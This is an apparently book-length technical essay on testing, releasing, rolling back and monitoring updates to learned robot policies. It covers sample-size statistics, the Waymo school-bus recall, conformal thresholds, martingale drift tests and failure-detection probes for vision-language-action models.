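The experiment covers only one model's written answers and a kind of data that few robot companies would knowingly use. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured robot actions before and after fine-tuning, but they trained on demonstrations that obeyed safety rules. After fine-tuning, all three policies they could compare broke the rules less often in runs where the robot touched an object. Neither study shows the same loss in robot actions. The second shows that good data can help, but not how much harm a narrow or careless dataset would do to a robot's movements.

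### Recovery functions that no longer fit

A recovery function is a routine for dealing with a failure, such as putting the load down and backing away after a bad grasp. It depends on assumptions about the policy that runs before it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grasping skill whose new version grips 40% harder and skips a check that the gripper is lined up with the object. Every grasp stays below the force limit and more of them succeed, so a comparison of success rates favours the new version. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the recovery function had relied on the alignment check.

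The same can happen to a fallback controller. Suppose that in testing, the controller stopped an arm moving at 1.0 m/s in 0.15 m. If a new policy moves the arm at 1.2 m/s, equally strong braking stops it in about 0.22 m, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The fallback controller's own tests still pass because the controller hasn't changed.

### Two updates on public roads

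In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a trial version of its driver-assistance software about a day after sending it to drivers, because they had reported false collision warnings and some cars had braked for no reason. Tesla restored the previous version and soon issued a corrected one. The fault was frequent enough to appear within hours, and the old software was ready to reinstall.

A rarer fault takes longer to find. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars might drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The news report *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected versions as those released from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, 5 November. This suggests that the August release introduced the fault, although the cause can't be determined from the list of versions alone. The incident that led to the federal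 investigation happened in Atlanta on 22 September, 33 days after the August release, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Cars meet stopped school buses only on school days and at certain hours, so even a large fleet can drive for weeks before anyone recognises such a fault.

Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no known collisions. Transport Topics reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district about the updates on 5 November. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the fix. Releasing an update in stages limits the harm if the update is faulty, but when the update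 corrects a known hazard, the vehicles still waiting for it remain hazardous for longer.

The district had asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later opened an inquiry into an incident on 12 January 2026 and similar ones involving Austin's school buses. It had not determined the cause when it announced the parties to the inquiry. The whole fleet should have had the fix by January, so either the repair was incomplete or the January incident had another cause. In both cases, an operator would have been wrong to treat the update as proof of safety.

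### Fixing the manifest and testing for regressions

Before testing an update, the developer has to fix exactly what the update contains. The full list is a manifest, and it covers every part of the approved unit that Yang and colleagues describe. Tai would include at least the following for a learned policy:

- a hash of the network's weights, which is a short code that changes if any weight does
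- the normalisation setting and a hash of the record it selects
- the number of action values, and which of them the record applies to
- the gripper convention, such as whether 1 means open or closed
- whether an action is a position or a displacement
- the control rate and how long the robot holds each action
- for policies that plan several actions at once, how many the robot carries out before replanning
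- the image processing, camera orientation and joint readings that the policy receives

The developer then compares the new manifest with the old one. Any unintended difference is a reason to stop. The developer uses the intended differences to choose which tests to run. For example, if the control rate has changed, the developer measures speed and stopping distance again.

Regression tests rerun situations that the old version handled properly, to check that the new version still does. They should include every past incident and near miss at the sites where the robot works. Many of these tests have a clear pass or fail result and need only a few runs, such as checking that the emergency stop meets its time limit or that the longest reaction time does not exceed the baseline record. The reaction time result is valid only if the engineer measures it on the real robot after the computer has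 warmed up.

Skills need testing in sequence as well as separately. A new grasp may hold a cup securely but at a different angle, so that the unchanged placing skill knocks it over. Tests of single skills can miss such failures and the need for a rollback. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose measuring how many chains of tasks still work after an upgrade and how often an upgrade has to be rolled back.

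### What to count in simulation

Simulation lets a developer run thousands of tasks without breaking anything, but the result depends on what the developer measures. Peng and colleagues wrote 200 household tasks with safety rules that are separate from the goal. In one group, the robot has to put a lid on a container before carrying it. A program checks the rules at every step of a run. Each task has a normal version and four variants, each of which changes the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the background. Each policy attempted all 1,000 scenarios three times.

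In normal conditions, the fine-tuned policies broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of their successful runs. π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, at 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. A developer who compared only their success rates would have missed this difference.

Counting only violations is also misleading, because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. Before fine-tuning, the policies completed less than 2% of the tasks but scored 78% to 83% for safety. Between half and four-fifths of that score came from runs in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the overall violation rate into two factors:

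violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

Fine-tuning raised the share of runs in which π0.5 touched an object from 41% to 84% and lowered its violation rate in those runs from 54% to 21%. Multiplying the contact share by the violation rate gives an overall violation rate of about 22% before fine-tuning and 18% after. For π0, the violation rate in runs with contact also fell, but contact became so much more frequent that the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%.

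π0 handled each object more carefully, but people nearby would have seen more violations per hour, so whether it became safer depends on whom the developer wants to protect. A release test should therefore report success without violations, violations in runs where the robot acted, and violations over all runs. It should also report each type of task separately, because results varied widely between tasks. No policy committed a violation when taking an object from a cluttered table, but in the cabinet tasks every fine-tuned policy succeeded safely in less than 2% of runs.

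Simulation was good at ranking policies but poor at predicting how often they would break a rule. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in 12 combinations of policy and condition, running each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on real arms. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but violation rates had a correlation of only 0.09. Some of the mismatch in violation rates may come from chance, since a 20% rate measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and some from scoring, since a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Still, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also warns that simulation can underestimate risk, because the simulated robot and surroundings differ from the real ones. A developer can use simulation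 to reject a version, but should not copy the simulated violation rate into the baseline record.

### How many runs are enough

If the new version completes n runs without an unsafe action, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 such runs, the bound is about 1%. A single failure in the 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs about 470 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

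Comparing two versions takes many more runs, because both rates are uncertain. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of runs for each version. The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist at 5%, in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per version.

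| What the test should show | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, with no failures | 300 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%, with no failures | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.01%, with no failures | 30,000 |
| A rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 per version |
| A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 per version |
| A rise from 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 per version |

The first row does not replace the fourth. If the old version failed in 0.2% of runs and the new one fails in 0.6%, the new one still has about a 16% chance of completing 300 clean runs. The developer would then record a failure rate below 1% and miss that the rate had tripled. Requiring 300 clean runs also rejects many good versions. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the test nearly four times in five.

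Proposed failure limits for robots are stricter than 1%. He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects. Supporting it would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 500 hours at one minute per run. They also cite a threshold for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours, which is far too strict to test directly.

A developer who cares only whether the new version is worse can use a one-sided test, which reduces the number of runs needed to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate to about 1,800 per version. Running both versions in identical simulated scenarios can reduce the number further. In the best case, the new version fails wherever the old one did and in another 1% of scenarios, and about 800 pairs of runs are enough. Learned policies often vary between runs of the same scenario, so the actual reduction will be smaller. None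 of these calculations helps if the test scenarios leave out the situation that triggers a fault. For example, thousands of drives without a school bus would not have revealed Waymo's fault.

### Shadow deployment, staged release and rollback

In shadow deployment, the new version receives live sensor data and computes its actions while the old version keeps control of the robot. Engineers examine the moments when the two versions' actions differ, especially those where the new version would have moved faster or come closer to a person. This tests the new version with real lighting, timing and people before it can move the robot.

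Shadow deployment cannot show what would have happened if the new version had been in control. If the old version turns left and the new one would have turned right, every later image comes from the left turn. Shadow deployment therefore tests single decisions better than whole tasks, and it reveals little about physical contact. Running two networks also heats the robot's computer, which might slow the version in control, so engineers should measure the reaction time again or run the new version on a separate machine.

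The next step is to give the new version control of a few robots. Suppose it causes one serious event in 10,000 hours of operation, and a fleet of 1,000 robots works ten hours a day. Releasing it to the whole fleet would cause about one such event a day. Releasing it to ten robots would cause about one every 100 days. This limits the harm, but a two-week trial would probably miss the fault. A small release is good for finding common faults, like Tesla's, before they spread. For rare faults, it mainly allows more time for shadow deployment and for watching milder events.

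The first robots to receive the update should work in varied conditions, and the developer should set the criteria for widening the release before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team under pressure to finish can explain away each bad result. The release might widen from 10 robots to 100 and then to all 1,000, with a minimum number of working hours at each step. The developer should continue monitoring after the last step.

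Engineers must be able to roll back the update at any point. The robot needs the complete old manifest, because old weights with a new normalisation record would be an untested combination. A rollback can also fail if the update changed the firmware or the format of stored data, or if a technician has since recalibrated a camera. The robot may be holding a load when it receives the rollback command, so it has to reach a safe state first. Engineers should rehearse the rollback on a real robot before release.

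### How well the staged procedure works

Qin and colleagues tested most of this procedure in simulation, on one robot arm with separate skills for grasping, aligning and placing. For each skill, they made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faults were changed interfaces, requests for wider permissions, worse behaviour and weakened recovery. They compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades. They counted an activation as unsafe if the version that took control then behaved unsafely.

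| Result in the final round | Never upgrade | Upgrade at once | Upgrade after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The checks removed the unsafe activations, but also most of the benefit. Immediate upgrades gained 7.4 percentage points in success over never upgrading, while checked upgrades gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. Qin and colleagues describe this as preserving most of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with their table. But the results varied so much between repetitions that the difference in success between immediate and checked upgrades could be due to chance. The checked versions still broke or nearly broke a rule in more than 9% of runs.

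Each stage found faults that others missed. The first comparison of old and new versions blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. Of the later detections, 60% came from tests in a sandbox, an isolated simulation, and 40% came from shadow running. One fault, repeated retries under live timing, never appeared in the sandbox. These percentages are shares of detections, not of faulty versions, because one version could trigger several detections.

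When Qin and colleagues disturbed the sensors, the actuators or the objects, rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts. They estimate from existing records, without rerunning the experiment, that it would have worked only 58% of the time if they had not checked beforehand whether each new version could recover. Real robots may do worse, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a physical arm has to move out of whatever position it is in. A robot therefore needs a way to stop safely that does not depend on a successful rollback.

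The finding of zero unsafe activations is also uncertain. The abstract and the main results table report 15 repetitions of six rounds, but the methods section reports five repetitions of eight rounds. If 15 is right, the 60% means that nine repetitions had an unsafe activation in the final round. Even with 15 repetitions, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The abstract also gives a rollback rate of 79.8%, while the results give 79.6%.

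Qin and colleagues tested their checks on faults they had planted, in the same categories that the checks examined. They acknowledge that this may make the method look better than it is, because a real update can fail in ways nobody thought to check. In another of their tests, the checks stopped every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. They define that rate as faulty versions accepted, which cannot be right if the checks stopped them all. A developer whose checks reject half of all good updates will soon want to loosen the checks, and some of the rejected updates would have corrected hazards.

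The experiment supports using several kinds of test, because one kind may reveal a fault that another misses. It is much weaker evidence for any particular failure rate on a real robot.

### Weekly updates

A company that updates its robots every week has to test each update within a week. If a run takes one minute, one robot needs about 38 hours to complete 2,300 runs. Repeating them in five conditions takes about 192 hours, which is longer than a week, although several robots can share the work. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% in a single condition takes about 390 hours.

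All of these tests can miss small losses. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% and each weekly update adds 0.02 percentage points. After a year the rate has doubled, but detecting a single step from 1.00% to 1.02% would take about 3.9 million runs per version. The developer therefore has to compare each new version with both the baseline and the version it replaces, just as the technician does with stopping times.

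Chance errors also accumulate over 52 updates. Even if no update changed the failure rate, a test at the 5% significance level would show a difference for two or three updates. If an update doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, a test with 80% power would miss it one time in five.

One option is to release different kinds of changes on different schedules. The developer can release new menus and corrected log files weekly after exact checks, and collect changes to the policy into a fully tested release every few months. The developer should use the manifest to categorise each update, because the size of a change is no guide. Tai's wrong normalisation record, for example, was a change to one setting. An urgent repair cannot wait for the next full release, so the developer may have to send it out after narrower tests and limit what the robots do until the remaining tests are complete.

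The slower schedule also delays improvements, so a robot that could have received a better person detector in March keeps the old one until June. Whether this delay is worse than the risk of a badly tested update depends on how serious the old detector's known fault is. The developer can often estimate that better than the chance that the update contains an unknown fault.

### Robots that keep learning in use

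A robot that learns while it works may change its policy after every task, so there is no fixed version to test. By the time a 2,300-run test is finished, its results apply to a policy that the robot no longer uses. If 100 robots learn separately, they end up with 100 different policies, and running the full test once on each would take 230,000 runs. Results from one robot are then weaker evidence about the others, which removes much of the advantage of having a fleet.

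Developers can avoid this by separating learning from control. The robot records its experience, a copy of the policy learns from it elsewhere, and the company tests and releases the copy like any other update. Qin and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which the robot's central decision-making stays fixed and developers release improvements as numbered versions of separate skills. They argue that if everything changed at once, engineers would struggle to find the cause of a fault or decide what to restore.

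A robot with a fixed policy adapts more slowly, so it may keep misjudging a new shelf until the next release. A compromise is to let it adjust a few quantities, such as its grip force or its map of the room, within tested limits. Testing at both ends of the range is enough only if the robot's behaviour changes steadily in between, which is a reasonable assumption for grip force but not for the weights of a neural network.

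In the meantime, protective functions that do not learn, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm directly, can preserve part of the margin as long as the robot's speed and stopping distance stay within their limits. But they will not prevent the policy from learning to carry an open container of hot liquid.

Training on data from daily use can also make the policy more dangerous. If workers give good ratings to the fastest deliveries, training on those ratings will favour speed, and the pressure for efficiency that Rasmussen described among people will start to shape the policy. Rolling back removes that influence, but also whatever the robot has learned about its site. If the shelves have moved since the old version was in use, the restored robot may have a smaller margin than when it was new.

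## Detecting a change on one robot while it works

A robot that passed every test before release can still have a dirty lens or a fault that the tests didn't cover, so some checking has to continue while it works. Programs called monitors do part of this checking by tracking measured quantities and raising an alarm when one crosses a threshold. Some monitors check a single run (one attempt at a task) and can stop the robot before the attempt goes wrong. Others compare many runs to detect changes in conditions, perhaps days before those changes cause harm.

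### What a monitor can watch

Hardware measurements are the easiest to interpret because they are in the same units as the baseline record. The robot can time its own control loop and log motor current, joint temperature and the gap between commanded and actual position. Every protective stop also tests the brakes, although only stops at a similar speed and load are comparable. These measurements show weak brakes, overheating and worn joints, but they don't show when a robot with healthy hardware has a policy that misjudges its task.

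A monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far the current camera image, or the network's internal summary of it, is from earlier examples. It can catch a tilted camera or an object the robot has never handled. It misses failures in familiar scenes, such as a badly timed grasp, and raises false alarms in new scenes that the policy handles well. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLA models, treats the false alarms as the more serious problem because developers build these models to handle tasks that were not in their training data.

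Another monitor runs the policy several times on the same image and compares the sampled actions. If the actions vary widely, the policy is probably uncertain. The monitor misses mistakes that the policy makes consistently, so it would probably have missed the policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* that kept making the same grasp after the object was gone. In *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one also made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST, a related model, 2.21 times slower. Lasting delays made most policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fail, so this monitor could itself cause failures. A version that needs less computation compares the overlapping parts of two successive plans, but it does not work for a policy such as OpenVLA that plans one action at a time.

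A monitor can also read the policy's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between image and action. A small second network, called a probe, learns from recorded runs which activations go with failure. The probe adds less than a millisecond of computing time, but it needs recorded failures to learn from and may miss a failure unlike any of them.

Task progress is the last candidate. A vision-language model can judge from the camera images whether the job is advancing, so it may notice that the carrot has landed beside the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models are slow and tend to recognise a failure only once it has fully developed. The probe it introduces was 13.1% more accurate than one such monitor and over 2,000 times faster. Simpler progress checks look for a robot that has stopped moving or keeps repeating itself,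 but the right check depends on the policy. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) found that π0 tended to repeat unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST tended to swing its arm about, and OpenVLA tended to stall. Checking whether the robot has stopped would therefore suit OpenVLA but miss most of π0's failures.

Except for the hardware checks, these monitors usually depend on the same cameras as the policy. If a shelf hides a worker, both receive an image of what looks like an ordinary room. Most of the learned detectors also train on whether the robot finished its task, so they would learn to classify a successful run as good even if the robot broke a safety rule along the way, as happened in some successful runs in *ManiGuard*.

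Speed also limits how these detectors can be used. VLA-TuG, the detector presented in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), produces one score each time the policy plans, which was every 400 ms in the paper's main simulation. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time, so a detector like this can supplement a laser scanner that stops the arm, but cannot replace it.

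### Setting the threshold

A learned monitor outputs a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets that threshold from the robot's own successful runs. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the robot in normal conditions and keep the n runs that succeed.
2. Record the highest score that the monitor gave during each one.
3. Choose α, the share of successful runs that may raise a false alarm, such as 5%.
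4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm whenever the score in a new run exceeds that value.

With 99 successful runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run is like the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, and only five of those places are above the threshold. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, whatever the score measures. *SAFE* uses a version of this method with a separate threshold for each moment of the run, because the scores of successful runs change as a task proceeds.

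The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 9%. Fewer runs weaken the guarantee. With 14 successful runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the simple version can guarantee is one in 15. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

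The calculation also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs closely enough that their order doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability. Drift is one reason a robot needs a monitor, but it breaks this assumption and makes conformal calibration less dependable. Dust on the lens, for example, could raise the scores of good runs and push the false alarm rate above 5%. It could also make failing runs look normal, so that the monitor misses them.

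Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much this matters in 14 simulated experiments that held back some of the tasks. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target on familiar tasks in 57% to 71% of the experiments, which is not surprising because its guarantee holds only on average. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of the experiments.

They propose a stricter method that sets one target for false alarms and another for failures caught in time, and returns a threshold only if the data support both with 90% confidence. When it returned a threshold, both targets held in every experiment on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of experiments and the detection target in 57% to 90%. But the method returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 experiments, probably the harder ones, while the standard method had to return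 one every time, so the comparison unfairly favors the new method. Returning no threshold is still useful, because an owner would learn before deployment that the monitor could not meet the requirement.

### How many alarms are true

Even a monitor that meets its targets can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 2% of runs fail, the monitor detects 90% of failures, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the monitor detects 18 of them. Of the 980 successful runs, 49 raise an alarm. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are true. In general,

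share of true alarms = π × T / [π × T + (1 − π) × F]

where π is the share of runs that fail, T the share of failures detected and F the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be true, F would have to fall to about 1.8%.

Drift can raise or lower this share. If it doubles the failure rate to 4% and the other values stay the same, 43% of alarms are true. If it also triples the false-alarm rate to 15%, the share falls to 20%. A technician who keeps checking alarms and finding nothing wrong may conclude that the monitor is faulty, even though the robot is failing twice as often as before. Whether it is worth stopping the robot for such an alarm depends on the consequences of stopping.

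Published figures can look much better because test sets contain many failures. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their detector's alarms are true. The strictest false-alarm target they tried was 10%. At that rate, if 2% of runs failed, 17% of alarms would be true even if the detector caught every failure.

### Evidence that builds up over many runs

A slow change may never produce a single alarming run, but a martingale test can add up weak evidence from many runs. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If nothing has changed, the quantity the test tracks has no tendency to grow, so a large value is evidence of change.

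Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a test for camera images. After each run, a small neural network receives two images in random order, one from the original data and one from the latest run, and has to pick the more recent. If conditions have not changed, it can only be right half the time, however well designed it is. The test then computes

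M = eˢ / [(1 + e) / 2]ⁿ

where n is the number of runs and S the number of correct picks. M starts at 1. Each correct pick multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54, which average to 1. A theorem known as Doob's inequality limits the chance that M ever reaches 100 without a real change to 1%. That limit covers the whole sequence of runs, whereas a conformal threshold allows its 5% of false alarms indefinitely. At 200 successful runs a day, that would be ten false alarms every day.

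With this formula, M needs at least 13 picks to reach 100, even if all of them are correct. If the network is right 80% of the time, an alarm takes about 26 runs on average, and at 70% it takes about 58. Below about 62%, M tends to shrink, so the test may never detect a change that the network can only just recognise.

Luo and colleagues tried the test on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained the network on morning and afternoon images, then ran the simulation as evening fell. The test detected the change in every trial, after 14.45 runs on average. An older martingale method took 161.18 runs on average and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. When they tilted the camera instead, the new test took 21.8 runs. It raised two false alarms in 300 trials without any change.

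Another experiment used a small robot that floats on a granite table and docks with a visual target. After each run, a white strip covered a little more of the target. The test raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30. The older method gave no warning before the failure. This was a single sequence of runs, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how often to expect one.

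Watching the inputs can give more warning than counting failures. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that loosens but holds until it falls out, so the robot's success rate stays perfect almost to the end. However, the test detects any visible change, including a freshly painted wall. It also needs a series of separate runs, because images from the same run are too similar to count as independent evidence. Luo and colleagues do not intend it to stop a robot in the middle of a task. A robot that does 100 runs a day completes 15 in less than four hours, but one that runs once a day would need two weeks.

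After an alarm, an engineer may decide that the new conditions are acceptable and restart the test with recent images as the reference. Each restart moves the standard a little, as NASA's reviews of the shuttle seals did, so the engineer should keep the original images for comparison.

### Finding the cause of a change

A technician who knows only that something has changed can't tell whether to clean the lens or retrain the policy. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several of these tests at once, each on a different quantity. When an aircraft's camera is failing, the images change but the aircraft's position on the runway varies much as before, whereas at a new airport both change. One test therefore monitors the images and another the estimated position, and the test that raises its alarm first suggests the cause.

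The table gives the average number of runs before an alarm, including the earlier result for nightfall.

| Change | New test | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Nightfall, simulated aircraft | 14 | 161 |
| Camera noise, simulated aircraft | 15 | 38 |
| New airport, simulated aircraft | 22 | 63 |
| Camera noise, floating robot | 23 | 32 |
| New starting position, floating robot | 18 | 58 |

The advantage over the older method was smallest for camera noise on the real robot. When Hindy and colleagues added a third test, for brightness, the test for the change that had occurred raised the first alarm in every trial with camera noise or a new airport, and in 89% of trials with a brightness change. Each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm from at least one of the three can be up to 3%.

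Diagnosing the cause correctly made the repair much more effective. Camera noise raised the squared error of the aircraft's position estimate from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.175, whereas general retraining reduced it only to 0.549. At a new airport, retraining that favoured recent images reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while a new sensor reduced it only to 0.759.

Hindy and colleagues also compared repairs prompted by an alarm with repairs on a fixed schedule. There were an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with scheduled repairs, and none with repairs prompted by an alarm. Doubling the frequency of scheduled repairs gave a lower average error than using alarms (0.248 against 0.281), but there were still 3.8 crashes because some changes happened just after a repair and caused a crash before the next one.

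These experiments did not include worn motors, brakes or gears. The same test could run on motor current, but stopping time already has a baseline and a limit in seconds, so comparing each measured stopping time with that limit is simpler and shows how much margin is left.

### Detectors for VLA models

Most recent detectors build on *SAFE*. It feeds the activations from the policy's final layer into a probe with only one or two layers, because a larger probe might memorise the training tasks. One version of the probe scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other is an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of the run so far. Both learn from complete runs labelled as successes or failures.

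The usual measure of such a detector is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over four combinations of policy and benchmark, all in simulation.

| What the monitor used | ROC-AUC on seen tasks, % | ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71 | 71 |
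| Distance from past runs (Mahalanobis) | 80 | 67 |
| Distance from past runs (cosine) | 81 | 74 |
| Activations (SAFE, adding up scores) | 81 | 78 |

The distance methods did well on familiar tasks but lost much of their advantage on new ones. They compared each activation with both past successes and past failures, so they did not measure unfamiliarity alone. Results also depended on the policy, which the averages don't show. STAC, which samples several plans and compares them with the previous ones, scored 85% on unseen tasks with π0-FAST, the best result in that setting, but 48% with π0, which is no better than guessing.

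SAFE's results on new tasks depend on how many tasks it has learned from. On the same benchmark of ten tasks, its developers trained it on seven and tested it on the other three, while Ma and colleagues trained it on three and tested it on the other seven. On unseen tasks, the adding-up version scored 73% for OpenVLA and 80% for π0-FAST after training on seven tasks, but 55% and 70% after training on three. Other details of the two experiments may also have differed, but an owner with recordings of only a few tasks should expect results closer to the lower figures.

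An alarm also has to arrive in time. SAFE's training labels mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the first seconds, when the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* corrects this by first training the probe on rough signs of trouble in the planned actions, such as plans that contradict each other. People then mark the start of the failure in about 15% of the training runs, those where the probe's predictions were least certain.

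Ma and colleagues scored each moment of a run instead of the run as a whole. On unseen tasks, their detector raised the ROC-AUC from SAFE's 77% to 91% for π0 and from 82% to 86% for π0-FAST. For OpenVLA it fell slightly, from 65% to 63%, and when they scored whole runs, the new detector was no better than guessing. They tested only in simulation. At the best threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of failure, but some alarms may still have come after their own failures began, offset by very early alarms in other runs.

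Podolinsky and colleagues use a harder test, in which a failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the start of the failure. They train VLA-TuG on the moments before a failure and discard everything after it, so the probe learns to recognize what leads to a failure rather than the failure itself. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

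| Early-detection score, % | SAFE (LSTM), seen | SAFE (LSTM), unseen | VLA-TuG, seen | VLA-TuG, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks, π0.5 | 76 | 35 | 75 | 48 |
| Ten long tasks, GR00T | 74 | 51 | 71 | 47 |
| New tasks | 65 | 40 | 68 | 40 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 65 | 41 | 67 | 47 |
| New skills | 63 | 30 | 68 | 39 |
| Real robot | 45 | 25 | 48 | 26 |

On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's largest lead over SAFE is 13 points, on the ten long tasks with π0.5, but with GR00T it falls slightly behind. In the next three rows, which come from a single benchmark, its lead grows from zero to nine points as the tasks become less familiar. A change of task, however, lowers both detectors' scores by far more than the gap between them. On a real robot doing an unfamiliar task, both are only slightly better than random alarms. That result comes from eight tasks, with one held out at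 a time. An AI model marked the failure times from video, so they may contain errors. The real-robot examples in *SAFE* are consistent with the detectors' weak real-robot results, since the alarms in the failed runs came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the detector for change by repeating runs with added objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions. They use these runs both to train SAFE's probe and to set its threshold. On a real arm, their measure of how well the scores separate failures from successes rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. They call this measure ROC-AUC but compute it from a limited set of thresholds, and a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 on it instead of the usual 0.5. The improvement is meaningful, but the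 values cannot be compared with those in *SAFE*.

Their other measure, F1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true. For π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run scored 0.73 because about 58% of those runs failed. In a factory where 2% of runs fail, an alarm on every run would score about 0.04. The detectors' F1 scores are also averages over values of α from 10% to 90%, and few owners would accept most of those false-alarm rates.

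A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on a small number of real runs did better than one trained and calibrated only on the real runs. An owner could therefore save scarce real recordings for setting the threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that varied runs do not restore the conformal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail on changes unlike those they collected.

### When an update changes the monitor

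A probe is trained to interpret the activations of one version of a policy. Retraining the policy can change those activations, so the same probe and threshold may then give different results. A new policy may also fail in new ways. For example, a monitor trained on π0's repeated grasps might miss π0-FAST's swinging.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in safety classifiers for text models in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. Their classifiers detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They trained a classifier on the original embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, so an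 engineer monitoring only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

The study is weak evidence about how large an update has to be to make the classifiers fail. Sahoo and colleagues warn that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they describe it as turning each embedding by only about one degree. But their formula for random noise, as written, adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. That moves an embedding of length 1 by about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns it by about 31 degrees. Unless they scaled the noise in a way that the formula leaves out, the classifiers failed after a large change. A real robot update might do more or less damage.

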